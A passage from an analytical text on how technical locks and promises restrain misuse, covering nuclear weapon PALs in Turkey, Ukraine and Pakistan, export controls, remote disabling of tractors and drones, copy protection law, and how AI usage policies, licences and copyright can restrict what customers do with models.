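Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had worried about such a situation before. They saw a "real threat in Turkey" that the leaders of a coup might seize a weapon and use it to threaten their rivals. They also believed that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered every weapon out of the country during the Turkish coup of 1960. Norstad denied it and said his staff had only checked that their routine evacuation plans were up to date.

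*The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a chapter of an official US Department of Defense history, reports that when Turkish troops landed in Cyprus in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave US European Command an order concerning aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. He feared that the invasion could set off a wider war, and he thought the Greek and Turkish governments dangerously unpredictable. Censors have blacked out the key words, but the remaining text suggests that he had nuclear weapons taken off the aircraft and missiles. This inference fits with a phone call during the crisis, in which Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured".

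The possessors' intentions were hard to judge. During the same days, Greece seized an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three meant for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo. A government willing to take conventional ammunition from its main ally might have considered taking nuclear weapons too. There is no sign that either government tried to seize one, but each had a lot to lose by trying. The United States supplied 90 per cent of Turkey's military equipment, and the Greek military government depended on American backing for what legitimacy it had.

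The danger returned a year later, after Congress stopped military aid to Turkey because of the invasion. Turkey closed American installations in response, but left two air bases open because of their role in NATO. In August 1975, General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Gerald Ford that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently the weapon stores. If the American officer in charge of a site could not reach his superiors, he had discretion to start shooting. Brown wanted to change that instruction except when a site faced an obvious raid. Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then getting the weapons out. Turkey made no move against the weapons, and Brown said the Turks had acted very responsibly.

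Guards, the removal of weapons and the allies' dependence on Washington therefore kept the weapons secure in both years. The episode still supports using locks. An officer guarding an unlocked weapon may have minutes to decide whether to fire on allied soldiers, because it may be too late to stop them once they have the weapon. If he knows that the weapon will stay useless for a few days, he can let them in and leave diplomats to resolve the standoff.

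Locks do not entirely remove concerns about the security of nuclear weapons. In October 2019, decades after the armed forces had finished fitting PALs to their battlefield weapons, a dispute between the United States and Turkey over Syria revived them for some 50 American weapons at Incirlik air base.

### Ukraine's missiles and Moscow's codes

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) lists the weapons.

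| Weapons in Ukraine | Launchers | Nuclear warheads | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19 missiles | 130 | 780 | Needed Russian maintenance |
| SS-24 missiles | 46 | 460 | A Ukrainian design, from a Ukrainian factory |
| Long-range bombers | 44 | 1,068, on cruise missiles | Tu-95 and Tu-160 aircraft |
| Tactical weapons | | 2,883 | All in Russia by July 1992 |

The first three rows add up to about 2,300 strategic warheads, while the usual figure is about 1,900. Both totals include the 1,240 warheads on the missiles, so the difference probably comes from how people count the bombers' weapons.

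For a while, it was unclear who possessed the nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The country's parliament claimed authority over every military unit on its territory the day it declared independence, but the officers had served Moscow, and many still felt loyal to it. In February 1992, crews flew six bombers from a Ukrainian base to Belarus, supposedly for training, and then on to Russia, and the aircraft never came back. In April, President Leonid Kravchuk asserted "administrative" control over the strategic forces, and a new Ukrainian centre took charge of every aspect of them except command and control.

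It was much clearer who held the keys. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had authority to launch, along with Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union. Agreements of December 1991 promised Ukraine a part in any decision to use the weapons, which its leader would make jointly with those of Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone line. But a few weeks later, Kazakhstan's president told the French foreign minister that Yeltsin had secretly given himself the power, by decree, to order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others.

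Ukraine wanted to enforce this promise with a lock of its own. Its parliament called for "technical means" to ensure that nobody used nuclear weapons from Ukrainian territory, and officials hoped for a "blocking button" that would let Kyiv stop a launch. Yakiv Aizenberg ran Khartron, the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance and targeting systems. At a meeting of Ukraine's Defence Council on 2 April 1992, he confirmed that nobody could build such a button into the system without Russia's agreement.

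Aizenberg's answer is good evidence that Ukraine could not quickly alter the Soviet system, but weaker evidence about what it could have done with several years and a determined programme. He was discussing a way to prevent a launch, and the meeting barely covered how Ukraine might gain the power to order one. The answer would probably have been different for a missile that Ukrainian engineers had designed than for one that Russia maintained. Since Ukraine never made a serious attempt, any estimate of how long it would have needed is a guess.

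Even a lock that Ukraine could eventually have bypassed might have been enough, because it gave others time to respond. Officers loyal to Moscow served at the bases, so an attempt to take control would have been hard to hide. When Kravchuk paused the shipment of tactical weapons in early 1992 and then announced his administrative control of the strategic forces, Moscow took both as signs that Ukraine might keep the bomb. Russia could also put pressure on Ukraine. In a letter that leaked in January 1992, Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Russian parliament's committee on international affairs, proposed threatening to cancel military orders from Ukrainian factories and reopening the question of who owned Crimea. In May, the Russian parliament declared the 1954 transfer of Crimea to Ukraine illegal.

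The dispute over possession of the tactical weapons ended without anyone testing a lock. Kravchuk had stopped the shipments because Ukraine could not verify that Russia was destroying the warheads. In April 1992, Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainian representatives help check their destruction. Shipments resumed, and the last of these weapons left Ukraine before the 1 July deadline.

### Why Ukraine gave the weapons up

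Some Western scholars expected Ukraine to keep the strategic weapons. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1993, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia by conventional means and that nobody would give it a meaningful security guarantee. Steven Miller of Harvard argued the opposite in the same issue. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, an NGO gave members of Ukraine's parliament translations of both articles, and the next day they asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's. Ukraine nevertheless gave up the weapons, and there are several competing explanations for why it did.

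One explanation credits the Soviet control system. In July 1990, while still a Soviet republic, Ukraine declared its intention not to receive, manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote that clause, later explained that technology and control systems would tie any Ukrainian nuclear force to Russia's, so a nuclear Ukraine could not be fully independent. On this account, the lock worked without anyone trying to break it. In the deterrence condition, it lowered B, the value of the weapons to their possessor, as well as raising C, the cost of getting control.

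A second explanation is that Ukraine would have struggled to maintain the weapons without Russia. It relied on Russia to service the warheads regularly and to maintain the SS-19s, whose liquid propellants were highly toxic and corrosive. Kravchuk worried about this dependence. Without maintenance, the weapons would have deteriorated even if Ukraine had had the codes. But Russia also depended on a Ukrainian factory to service missiles in Russia. Stanislav Konyukhov, the chief designer at the bureau behind the SS-24, proposed using this as leverage to get Russia to maintain the warheads in Ukraine. Even he did not want to keep a nuclear force permanently, and he suggested gradually replacing the SS-24s with precise conventional weapons.

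A third explanation is diplomatic. The United States and its allies insisted from the start that no new nuclear state should emerge from the Soviet collapse. In May 1992, Ukraine became a full party to START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, but it had to commit to joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Later that year, its foreign ministry began to argue that Ukraine rightfully owned the weapons on its soil. By claiming ownership, Kravchuk and the ministry were seeking security guarantees and payment for the nuclear material in the warheads, not saying they would keep the weapons.

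Sinovets and Budjeryn themselves emphasise Ukrainian leaders' thinking. They looked for signs that the government had seriously considered using the weapons to deter Russia and found very few. Most leaders saw the arsenal as a political liability, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned much of the country against anything nuclear. Their argument is persuasive, but many records remain classified, and what is known of the Defence Council meeting comes from one participant's account.

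These explanations are largely compatible. The control system kept Ukraine from using the weapons at short notice, which gave the other governments time to negotiate, and maintenance costs made a long delay unattractive to Ukraine. But a possessor can still bargain over something it cannot use. Ukraine could do so because Russia could not remove 176 missiles from their silos overnight or without Ukrainian cooperation.

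None of this shows how strong the lock was. Ukraine had little desire to run a nuclear force and much to lose by trying, so even a fairly weak lock might have been enough. A Ukrainian government that wanted the bomb as much as Mearsheimer expected would have been a much better test.

### The Budapest Memorandum

On 5 December 1994, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Budapest Memorandum. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to threaten it, use force against it or coerce it economically. China and France gave assurances separately. Ukraine had asked for guarantees, but the memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for it. If someone attacked Ukraine or threatened it with nuclear weapons, the three countries would seek action from the United Nations Security Council,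 where Russia has a veto. The signatories would consult one another if a dispute arose over the commitments. Ukraine gave up the weapons as agreed, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

Russia broke its promise in 2014, when it seized Crimea and stirred up a war in eastern Ukraine, and again in 2022 with a full-scale invasion. By late 2014, 49.3 per cent of Ukrainians favoured becoming a nuclear state again, according to a poll that Sinovets and Budjeryn cite. The previous high had been 33 per cent, in 1994.

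The whole world could see Russian troops in Crimea, so p, the probability that someone notices and proves a breach, was close to one. But L, the penalty, was too weak to deter Russia. No court could make Russia withdraw, and the other signatories were willing to impose sanctions and send weapons but not to go to war with a nuclear power. A promise restrains a state this strong only as far as other states will enforce it or its own government values keeping its word.

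The lock held and the promise failed, but they were tested under such different conditions that the outcomes don't show locks are better. The lock had to restrain a government that had mostly decided to give the weapons up, and only for less than five years. The promise had to restrain a much stronger government that wanted its neighbour's territory, and more than 19 years passed before Russia openly broke it by force. If Russia had been the one locked out of the weapons, or Ukraine the only one making promises, the results might have been reversed.

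The lock also could not replace the promise, because it protected Russia and other countries from a launch ordered by Kyiv but did not protect Ukraine from Russia. If Ukraine had kept the missiles without gaining control of them, it could not have fired them at an invader. In 1994 it had to choose between accepting the assurances and starting an expensive nuclear programme against the wishes of Moscow and Washington. Nobody knows whether such a programme would have deterred Russia in 2014 or provoked an attack much earlier.

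### Pakistan and the fear of a hidden switch

Unlike Ukraine, which had inherited another country's locks, Pakistan could decide whether to accept them. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon, and many US government nuclear experts wanted to share PAL technology with Pakistan. Harold Agnew, the physicist who had questioned the sentry at the German airfield, thought that preventing unauthorised use mattered more than which country owned the weapon.

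Pakistan feared that an American lock would contain a hidden off-switch that let Washington disable the weapons in a crisis. The fear was reasonable because Pakistan, even though it would have chosen the codes, could not have been sure that it was the only key-holder. To check, it would have had to take the lock apart and understand every component, which the United States had strong reasons not to allow. American engineers might also have had to learn how Pakistan's weapons worked, which Pakistan kept closely guarded, before they could fit a lock that was hard to bypass.

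The US government also concluded that it could not lawfully transfer the lock technology to Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help Pakistan, or any other state outside the five recognised nuclear powers, to make or acquire nuclear weapons. A lock makes a weapon harder to misuse but can also make it more useful. American generals, for example, had found that they could place locked weapons further forward.

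The United States had found a way around a similar difficulty with France in the early 1970s. French scientists described their own work on locks, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track, a practice known as "negative guidance". The method also suits a recipient who fears a hidden switch, because the recipient builds the device itself, though it must still reveal a good deal about its work. When China asked for information about PALs in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would disclose too much about American weapon design.

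The United States paid mainly for better guarding of Pakistan's arsenal. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that it had spent about $100 million since 2001 on a secret programme that supplied helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. American officials believed that Pakistan had developed its own version of a PAL and that the arsenal was well secured. Outsiders cannot test those beliefs with public information. The Minuteman case is a reason for caution, because McNamara was just as confident about American locks.

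## Locks on exported weapons, machines and copyrighted files

Nuclear weapons are few and guarded, but most locked products are sold by the thousand to buyers the seller may never see again. A lock on such a product has to work without guards, and someone who breaks it once may be able to break it on every other copy.

### Portable weapons with an expiry date

In November 2002, attackers in Mombasa, Kenya, fired shoulder-launched missiles at an Israeli airliner. The United States responded by negotiating an agreement among arms-exporting countries that called for technical and procedural controls on new missiles of this kind. *Stealing the Sword* (2007), a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, examined which other weapons needed such controls. Its main candidate was a GPS-guided mortar round, because terrorists could fire one from anywhere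 in an area too large for security forces to search. Nobody had yet begun to develop the version that worried RAND most, so there was still time to design a lock into it.

The proposed lock is based on the PAL. A unit would enter a code to enable its weapons before taking them into the field. The weapons would disable themselves after a set time or outside a set area. A disabled round would still fly, but without guidance, like an ordinary mortar round.

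The time limit is a compromise between the risk to soldiers, whose weapon may fail when they need it, and the risk to civilians far from the battlefield, who may be attacked with a stolen one. For example, if a weapon stays enabled for a month, soldiers can use it during that time without waiting for codes that General Lemnitzer worried might never arrive, but a thief can also use it for the rest of that month.

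RAND did not try to design a lock that could withstand a national laboratory. It reasoned that any group able to defeat the lock could probably build a similar weapon anyway, so further protection would add cost for little benefit. James Bonomo, the study's lead author, conceded in RAND's *International Cooperation Needed to Keep Terrorists from Gaining Advanced Weapons* (2007) that terrorists might eventually overcome the controls, but said that doing so would take significant effort and the altered weapons would probably be unreliable. He thought this would be enough to deter them, which is plausible for a group that has one chance at an attack and can use a car bomb instead.

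The proposal does little about weapons that already exist, so an agreement on new missiles would leave old ones without locks. RAND thought technical controls would be practical only for some weapons not yet in service, because a lock added to a finished design is easier to get around.

### End-use agreements and Ukraine's rocket launchers

Arms sales normally come with a promise from the buyer. A government that receives American weapons, for example, signs an end-use agreement promising to use them only for approved purposes, such as self-defence, and not to pass them on without permission. If the government breaks the agreement, the supplier's main remedy is to stop supplying it.

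The United States has used that remedy, with mixed results. It halted military aid to Turkey because Turkey had used American weapons in its 1974 invasion of Cyprus. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978, and Turkish troops are still in Cyprus. In 1982 the Reagan administration suspended shipments of cluster munitions to Israel over their use in Lebanon, again after the harm had occurred. RAND also doubted that rules could keep weapons out of the wrong hands, partly because of past American experience with arms transfers.

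In 2022 the United States reportedly used a technical lock to back up a promise from Ukraine. It had sent Ukraine 20 HIMARS, truck-mounted rocket launchers, with rockets that reach about 50 miles, and Ukraine had agreed not to use them to strike Russia. TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* cites a December report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the Pentagon had secretly modified the launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to nearly 200 miles. The German broadcaster DW adds that the block would work even if Ukraine bought the missiles elsewhere, and that the aim was to reduce the risk of escalation with Russia. The report relies on unnamed American officials, so the modification is likely but not confirmed.

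Ukraine had kept its promise up to then, according to Newser's *US Tweaked the Weapons It Gave Ukraine*. It had good reason to, because the whole world would have noticed a long-range strike on Russia and Ukraine depended on American ammunition, so both p and L were high. A lock could still help if Kyiv changed its mind or a unit disobeyed orders. But because the lock was secret, it could only have worked at the moment of firing, and could not discourage Ukraine from looking for the missiles or reassure Moscow.

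The military analyst Gustav Gressel told DW that the United States could reverse the modification. In 2023 the United States supplied ATACMS after all, and Ukraine fired them. Washington banned their use on Russian territory, relying on Ukraine's promise where it had reportedly relied on the lock before. Ukraine respected the ban for about a year, until President Biden lifted it in November 2024.

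### The F-35 "kill switch"

In early 2025, when relations between Washington and its allies were tense, a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35, a fighter aircraft that twenty countries have signed up to buy or fly. The rumour resembled Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch in American nuclear locks. On 7 March the Swiss defence department denied that anyone could block its aircraft from outside, and said that Switzerland needed nobody's consent to use them in its own defence. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports a similar rebuttal from Belgium. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* quotes the Pentagon office that runs the programme as saying on 18 March, "There is no kill switch".

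No public evidence contradicts these denials, but they are not strong evidence. The governments and the manufacturer all had reasons to reassure the public, and a buyer would struggle to check millions of lines of software.

The United States may not need a kill switch to disable exported F-35s, because it controls the regular upgrades they require. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) warned that delaying these upgrades could ground a whole fleet. Spare parts also circulate among the countries that fly the aircraft. Withholding support would take longer to work than a switch, so an ally with spare parts in stock could probably fight a short war against American wishes, but not a long one.

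This dependence also strengthens the end-use agreement, because a buyer that breaks its word can lose the use of aircraft it has already paid for. But it can also put buyers off. By the time of the Pentagon's denial, two allies had said publicly they were reconsidering future fighter purchases, according to Breaking Defense (2025), although the United States had not disabled any aircraft.

### Stolen tractors

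In spring 2022, Russian troops reportedly took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some travelled 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that they could not start the combine harvesters. It is uncertain who switched them off, because the reports all go back to CNN, whose source was an unnamed Ukrainian businessman. Popular retellings credit John Deere, while the trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) credits the dealership, Agrotek. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* (2022) points out that the reports do not identify who did it.

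The lock did not prevent the theft, apparently because the thieves did not know about it. It made the machines less valuable to them, though not worthless. According to World Agritech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted* (2022), the businessman said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants to work on the lock, and that they could still make some money from spare parts.

The machines' GPS showed where they were, but no Ukrainian police officer could go to Chechnya to collect them, so in terms of the delay test, the alarm worked but there was no response. If the consultants had enough time and skill, the lock only slowed them down. The lock may do more good in future, because looters who have heard the story have less reason to take a modern harvester.

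### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, removed a lock from drones that people already owned. From 2013 its software kept drones out of restricted areas such as airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025 it began replacing these no-fly zones in the United States with warnings through an update to its flight app, as DJI (2025) announced. A pilot near an airport now gets an alert and can fly on.

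DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade none had made such zones compulsory. The company's maps did not always match those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The lock also delayed lawful flights, because a pilot who already had instant official approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI said these delays were unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work.

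The pilots' association AOPA noted that the announcement came ten days after a US government notice that could lead to a ban on DJI drones. DJI denied any political motive. Its denial is supported by the fact that it had begun the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

There is some evidence that the old zones worked. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations* (2019), a study of drone flights near a runway approach and three heliports, found that DJI-style geofencing deterred flights only where it imposed restrictions as well as warnings. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic restrictions had contributed to safety, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*.

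Sightings data do not show a clear rise since the change. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 304 reports for the last quarter of 2025, against 382 for the same quarter of 2019, when the lock was still in place. The doubling in the title is mostly seasonal, since the second quarter of 2025 had slightly more reports than the second quarter of 2026. These data are weak, however, because pilots make mistakes. Investigators found no evidence of a drone after two alarming reports near New York in June 2026.

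Without the lock, American airports depend more on the law. Drones must now broadcast an identifying signal, which raises an offender's chance of being caught, and the FAA can fine an operator up to $75,000 per violation. The FAA lists fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025. If, for illustration, a pilot has a 1 per cent chance of paying the largest of these, the expected cost is about $370. Catching someone during a flight is also difficult. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, found that most flights were too short to leave much opportunity to intervene.

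Careless hobbyists are probably the most affected. They gain little from flying near a runway, so even a weak lock would stop them, but some will ignore a warning. A smuggler delivering drugs to a prison has more to gain, and could always have bought a drone without such a lock from another company.

### Why one unlocked copy is enough

A thief who steals a locked nuclear weapon does not have the code, but someone who buys a film on disc needs a player that can unlock it to watch it. Copy protection must therefore hide the key from customers even though their own players use it.

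*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, explained why locks on copyrighted files fail. They assumed that some users will always obtain a popular work in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link them. Under these assumptions, one unlocked copy is enough to supply everyone through a network the researchers called the darknet, which includes email and discs passed between friends.

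The number of customers makes a leak almost certain. Suppose each customer independently has a probability q of unlocking a film and sharing it. With N customers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each buyer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking a film, a film with 1,000 buyers has about a 1 per cent chance of leaking. With a million buyers, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. If a better lock cuts each buyer's chance to 1 in a million, a film with a million buyers still has a 63 per cent chance of leaking.

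Biddle and colleagues describe some locks as "break once, break everywhere", meaning that what someone learns by breaking one copy opens all the others. DVDs had such a lock, and the code that defeated it spread through websites and appeared on T-shirts. PAL designers avoided the problem by giving weapons different codes, and RAND wanted the same independence for mortars. Separate codes help a great deal with physical products, since a thief with ten harvesters must break ten locks. They help much less with a film, because people can download an unlocked copy without breaking anything. Likewise, once someone has removed an open-weight model's safeguards, others can use the unlocked copy.

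How much a leak matters depends on how easily people can share copies. Biddle and colleagues argued that even a sophisticated lock would be useless if everyone could find and download any film instantly, while even a weak one would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups.

### How friction affects ordinary customers

Copy protection can still be worth having if most customers choose whatever is easiest. One piece of evidence is Napster, a music-sharing service launched in 1999, whose central index of songs made it an easy legal target. When the courts forced it to block copyrighted music, the range of songs shrank and users left, though many could go to other services.

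Gnutella, a later file-sharing network with no central index, is another example. Biddle and colleagues cite measurements showing that a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files, while many users downloaded without sharing anything. Sharing slowed a home internet connection and exposed the user to legal action, and these modest drawbacks apparently deterred many people. DVDs also succeeded commercially even though the code to unlock them had spread around the world, perhaps because films were still slow to download.

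Locks also inconvenience paying customers. Biddle and colleagues predicted that a shop would probably earn more from unprotected songs than from locked ones, since a locked song is worth less than the free copy it competes with. Apple had removed the locks from the songs in its music shop by 2009. A film or music company can also mark each copy with the buyer's identity instead of locking it. People can still copy the file, but a shared copy can be traced to its buyer. The four researchers were unsure whether this would deter people from sharing, but they expected it to cause some unease. Marking every copy is also expensive.

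None of this evidence applies easily to dangerous uses of AI. A film studio succeeds if 95 per cent of its viewers pay, but a lock meant to prevent a mass-casualty attack can stop 95 per cent of would-be attackers and still fail disastrously.

### Laws against breaking locks

Anti-circumvention law combines the two kinds of restriction by adding legal penalties to technical locks. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to make or distribute tools designed for that purpose. The copyright owner can sue, and violations are crimes if they are wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The European Union's 2001 copyright directive requires member states to provide similar protection against both the act and the tools, but lets them choose the penalties.

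In the deterrence condition, the law adds an expected penalty for breaking the lock, on top of any penalty for what the person does next. A film studio can sue over the break itself without proving that anyone copied the film. The ban on tools is instead meant to keep C high for everyone else after one expert has worked out how to break the lock.

Legal enforcement works only against people a court can reach. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered a hacker magazine to stop publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The court could enforce the order against the magazine, which had a known editor and address, but anonymous users around the world already had copies of the program.

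The law can also forbid harmless acts. A farmer may need to get past a software lock to repair his own tractor. Since 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions to section 1201 every three years, has allowed owners to do this for diagnosis, repair and lawful modification. But these exceptions do not allow anyone to sell the farmer a tool for doing it. The EU directive instead requires member states to ensure that people entitled to certain copyright exceptions, such as some libraries and disabled readers, can use them.

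Because these are copyright laws, they do not protect every lock. In 2004 a US appeals court rejected a garage-door company's section 1201 claim against a rival that sold compatible remote controls. Customers were entitled to open their own garages, and the remotes did not help anyone infringe a copyright. A developer who sued someone for removing a model's safeguards could face a similar objection, since the safeguards restrict what the model does and may not protect a copyrighted work.

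Researchers who test AI models for bias and harmful output asked for their own exception to section 1201 in 2024. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The office concluded that the main obstacle to their work was the developers' control over their own platforms, including the power to close a researcher's account, rather than section 1201.

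## What a contractual restriction on AI use can and cannot do

A developer's right to close a customer's account over a forbidden use usually comes from a contract, like the one the tenant-screening firm accepted when it signed up for its hosted model. If the developer has no filter against profiling, only the contract restricts the firm from building the social media profiles it wants.

### From the clause to the remedy

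What a contract restricts depends on its wording. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, bars customers from combining personal data from several sources into profiles "for sale, licensing, or disclosure to third parties" without the awareness and agreement of the people concerned. This seems to cover the firm, which sells its reports to landlords, but the clause applies only to profiles made "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy", and the firm's lawyer could argue that screening tenants is a permitted use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) leave less room for argument because they prohibit any "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior".

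If the firm is OpenAI's customer and goes ahead anyway, OpenAI can respond in several ways. The waiting periods below come from OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of its contract with companies. The other times are rough estimates.

| Step | What OpenAI must know | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Nothing yet | Seconds |
| Discovery | What the firm asked for, and whether the applicants agreed to it | A day, a year or forever |
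| Suspension | That there is a credible risk of harm, or a repeated or material violation | As little as a day, after reasonable efforts to warn the firm |
| Termination for breach | Which term the firm broke, and that the breach is material | 30 days from written notice, unless the firm puts things right |
| Injunction | Enough to persuade a court that the firm is misusing the service | No set waiting period |
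| Arbitration | Enough to prove the breach and the size of OpenAI's own loss | Up to 60 days of talks, then the arbitration itself |

Discovering a breach is the least certain step. The terms let OpenAI use customers' requests and the model's answers to enforce its policies, so it can look for profiling. But a request to summarise someone's posts looks the same whether or not that person consented. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to see the firm's consent forms or hear from an employee or an applicant.

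Suspension is the quickest remedy, because OpenAI only has to stop answering the firm's requests. The contract gives OpenAI the right to do this. Without such a term, a developer that cut off a paying customer on a suspicion might itself be in breach.

Compensation is harder to get. The firm harmed the applicant who lost a flat, while OpenAI may have lost nothing and even earned fees from the forbidden requests. OpenAI would have to put a figure on any damage to its reputation. The terms also cap each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A firm that pays $500 a month and breaks the rules through ordinary carelessness would owe at most $6,000. Deliberate profiling probably counts as wilful misconduct, which would lift the cap, but OpenAI would still have to show a loss.

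Contracts can partly fix this. Under the same terms, a customer that breaks the rules must cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues OpenAI over it, so the firm would pay if the applicant sued OpenAI. The cap does not apply to these costs. The two sides can also agree in advance on a sum owed for each breach, though American courts refuse to enforce a sum that is really a penalty.

### The same rule with and without a switch

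Developers' rules closely resemble one another. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, compared the terms of several open-weight models and found a lot of shared wording. They quote the harassment clauses of Meta's Llama models and of BigScience, a research collaboration that released a model under one of the first Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs). These licences let people use a model except for listed harmful purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar clauses for their hosted models.

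| Terms | Part of the clause on harassment | What the developer can do without a court |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" | Warn the user, slow down or end access |
| OpenAI | "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" | End access |
| Llama | "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" | Ask websites to remove copies |
| BigScience | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | Ask websites to remove copies |

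The policies for hosted models differ more in how they treat governments. OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless it has reviewed and approved them, and its exceptions apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic lists forbidden uses, such as predictive policing and "battlefield management", but may negotiate different limits with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate. Both developers decide who gets an exception, and the public may never see the terms.

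Many open-weight models have no contractual restrictions on how they are used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 85 per cent came with an explicit licence, but only 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable-use policy. About three in five used a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use, change and share the model.

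A permissive licence can also weaken a usage policy the developer publishes elsewhere. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and does not mention the policy in their documentation. A user who reads only the licence would reasonably conclude that any legal use is allowed. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override the policy in a dispute.

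Even developers who choose restrictions may leave out the most dangerous uses. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that helps people write their own RAIL, with ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Clauses on warfare and on injury or death were among the least popular in the 308 licences they studied. The researchers suspect that people found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm. Users wrote these licences between March 2024 and May 2025 and might choose differently now.

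### Can anyone own a model's weights?

A contract does not bind someone who never agreed to it. Most people who download a model never negotiate with its developer, and some get their copy from a third party. American courts usually enforce terms that a user had to accept by clicking a button, but they are sceptical of terms that are merely linked. People often re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, so the next user may not know that any terms exist.

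Copyright would solve this problem, because it applies to everyone. If Meta holds a copyright in Llama's weights, a stranger who copies them needs Meta's permission, and Meta can attach conditions to it. Someone who broke those conditions could face a claim for copyright infringement even if they had never promised Meta anything. Software companies have long enforced their licences this way.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably can't use copyright to enforce restrictions on model weights. American copyright protects only human authorship. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think the same applies to training, because people choose the data and the method but an automated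 process sets the billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

The best argument that copyright protects model weights is that computer programs also become long strings of numbers that nobody reads, and copying those strings infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley answer that a program's numbers are a translation of code that a person wrote, while nobody writes weights in the same sense. A developer may well own the code that runs the weights, but users can usually replace it with someone else's. No court has settled the question, and a judge who saw the choice of training data as creative could rule that copyright protects the weights.

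Without copyright, the developer can rely only on its contract, and federal copyright law may override even that. Congress decided what copyright protects, and some courts will not let a company use a contract to claim a similar right over material it does not own. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law barred the claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California reached a similar conclusion about X, the social media company, which had sued a firm for collecting and selling public posts. Other courts follow a 1996 decision that enforced a software licence against a buyer who had never signed it, so the result may depend on where the developer sues.

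These cases matter most for terms against copying, such as a ban on using a model's answers to train a competitor. Henderson and Lemley expect rules against harassment or malware, which concern what the user does to other people, to fare better. The Californian judge also distinguished X's mass terms from a contract that two sophisticated companies negotiate at arm's length. The argument is therefore strong against a licence on a download page but much weaker against a signed agreement with a bank.

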